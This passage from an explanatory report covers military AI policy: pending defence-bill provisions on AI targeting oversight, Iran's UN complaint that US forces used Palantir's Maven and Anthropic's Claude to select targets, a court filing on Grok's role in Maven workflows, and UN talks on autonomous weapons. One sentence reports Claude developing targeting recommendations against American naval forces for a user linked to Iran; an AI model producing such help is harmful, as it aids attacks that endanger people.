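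Neither version specifies how much time or independent evidence a reviewer needs. A repository of failures would omit cases where a person caught the mistake, unless the Pentagon chose to log refusals too. Just Security adds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian-harm assessment specific to AI, and that the proposals do not address the pace of AI-assisted campaigns.

Negotiators from the House and Senate must agree on a single text before the bill goes to the president, usually in December or January. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, has described the bill as "almost done", but negotiators have apparently not published a compromise as of early December 2026. They could still change or drop the AI provisions.

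### Iran's complaint at the United Nations

On 24 November, Iran took the dispute to the UN Security Council. Its ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, named Maven and Claude and said that neither technology nor private companies could shield the United States from accountability, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). He called for individual criminal accountability for attacks on civilians. Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026) reports that Iran also demanded reparations.

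Darzi alleged that the US military had used Palantir's and Anthropic's systems to select about 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). The Pentagon has given nearly the same figure. Just Security reports that in June the department's AI chief swore in a court filing that xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The filing also indicates that Grok was used within Maven itself during the war.

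The filing supports the scale of Iran's claim but not its use of the word "select", because contributing to a workflow could mean proposing a target, matching it with a bomb or summarising a report. Iran's complaint is also in tension with Anthropic's finding that a user it linked to Iran had Claude develop targeting recommendations against American naval forces.

The Security Council is unlikely to do much, because the United States can veto any resolution. Other UN talks are moving slowly and, like Directive 3000.09, mostly treat weapons separately from the software that recommends targets. In September, government experts in Geneva discussed a draft text on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework. Separate UN talks in June covered military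 AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), says armed forces are rapidly adopting AI to help choose targets, decide how much force to apply and judge the likely civilian toll. That would include software like Maven, but the June talks were informal and could not impose rules.
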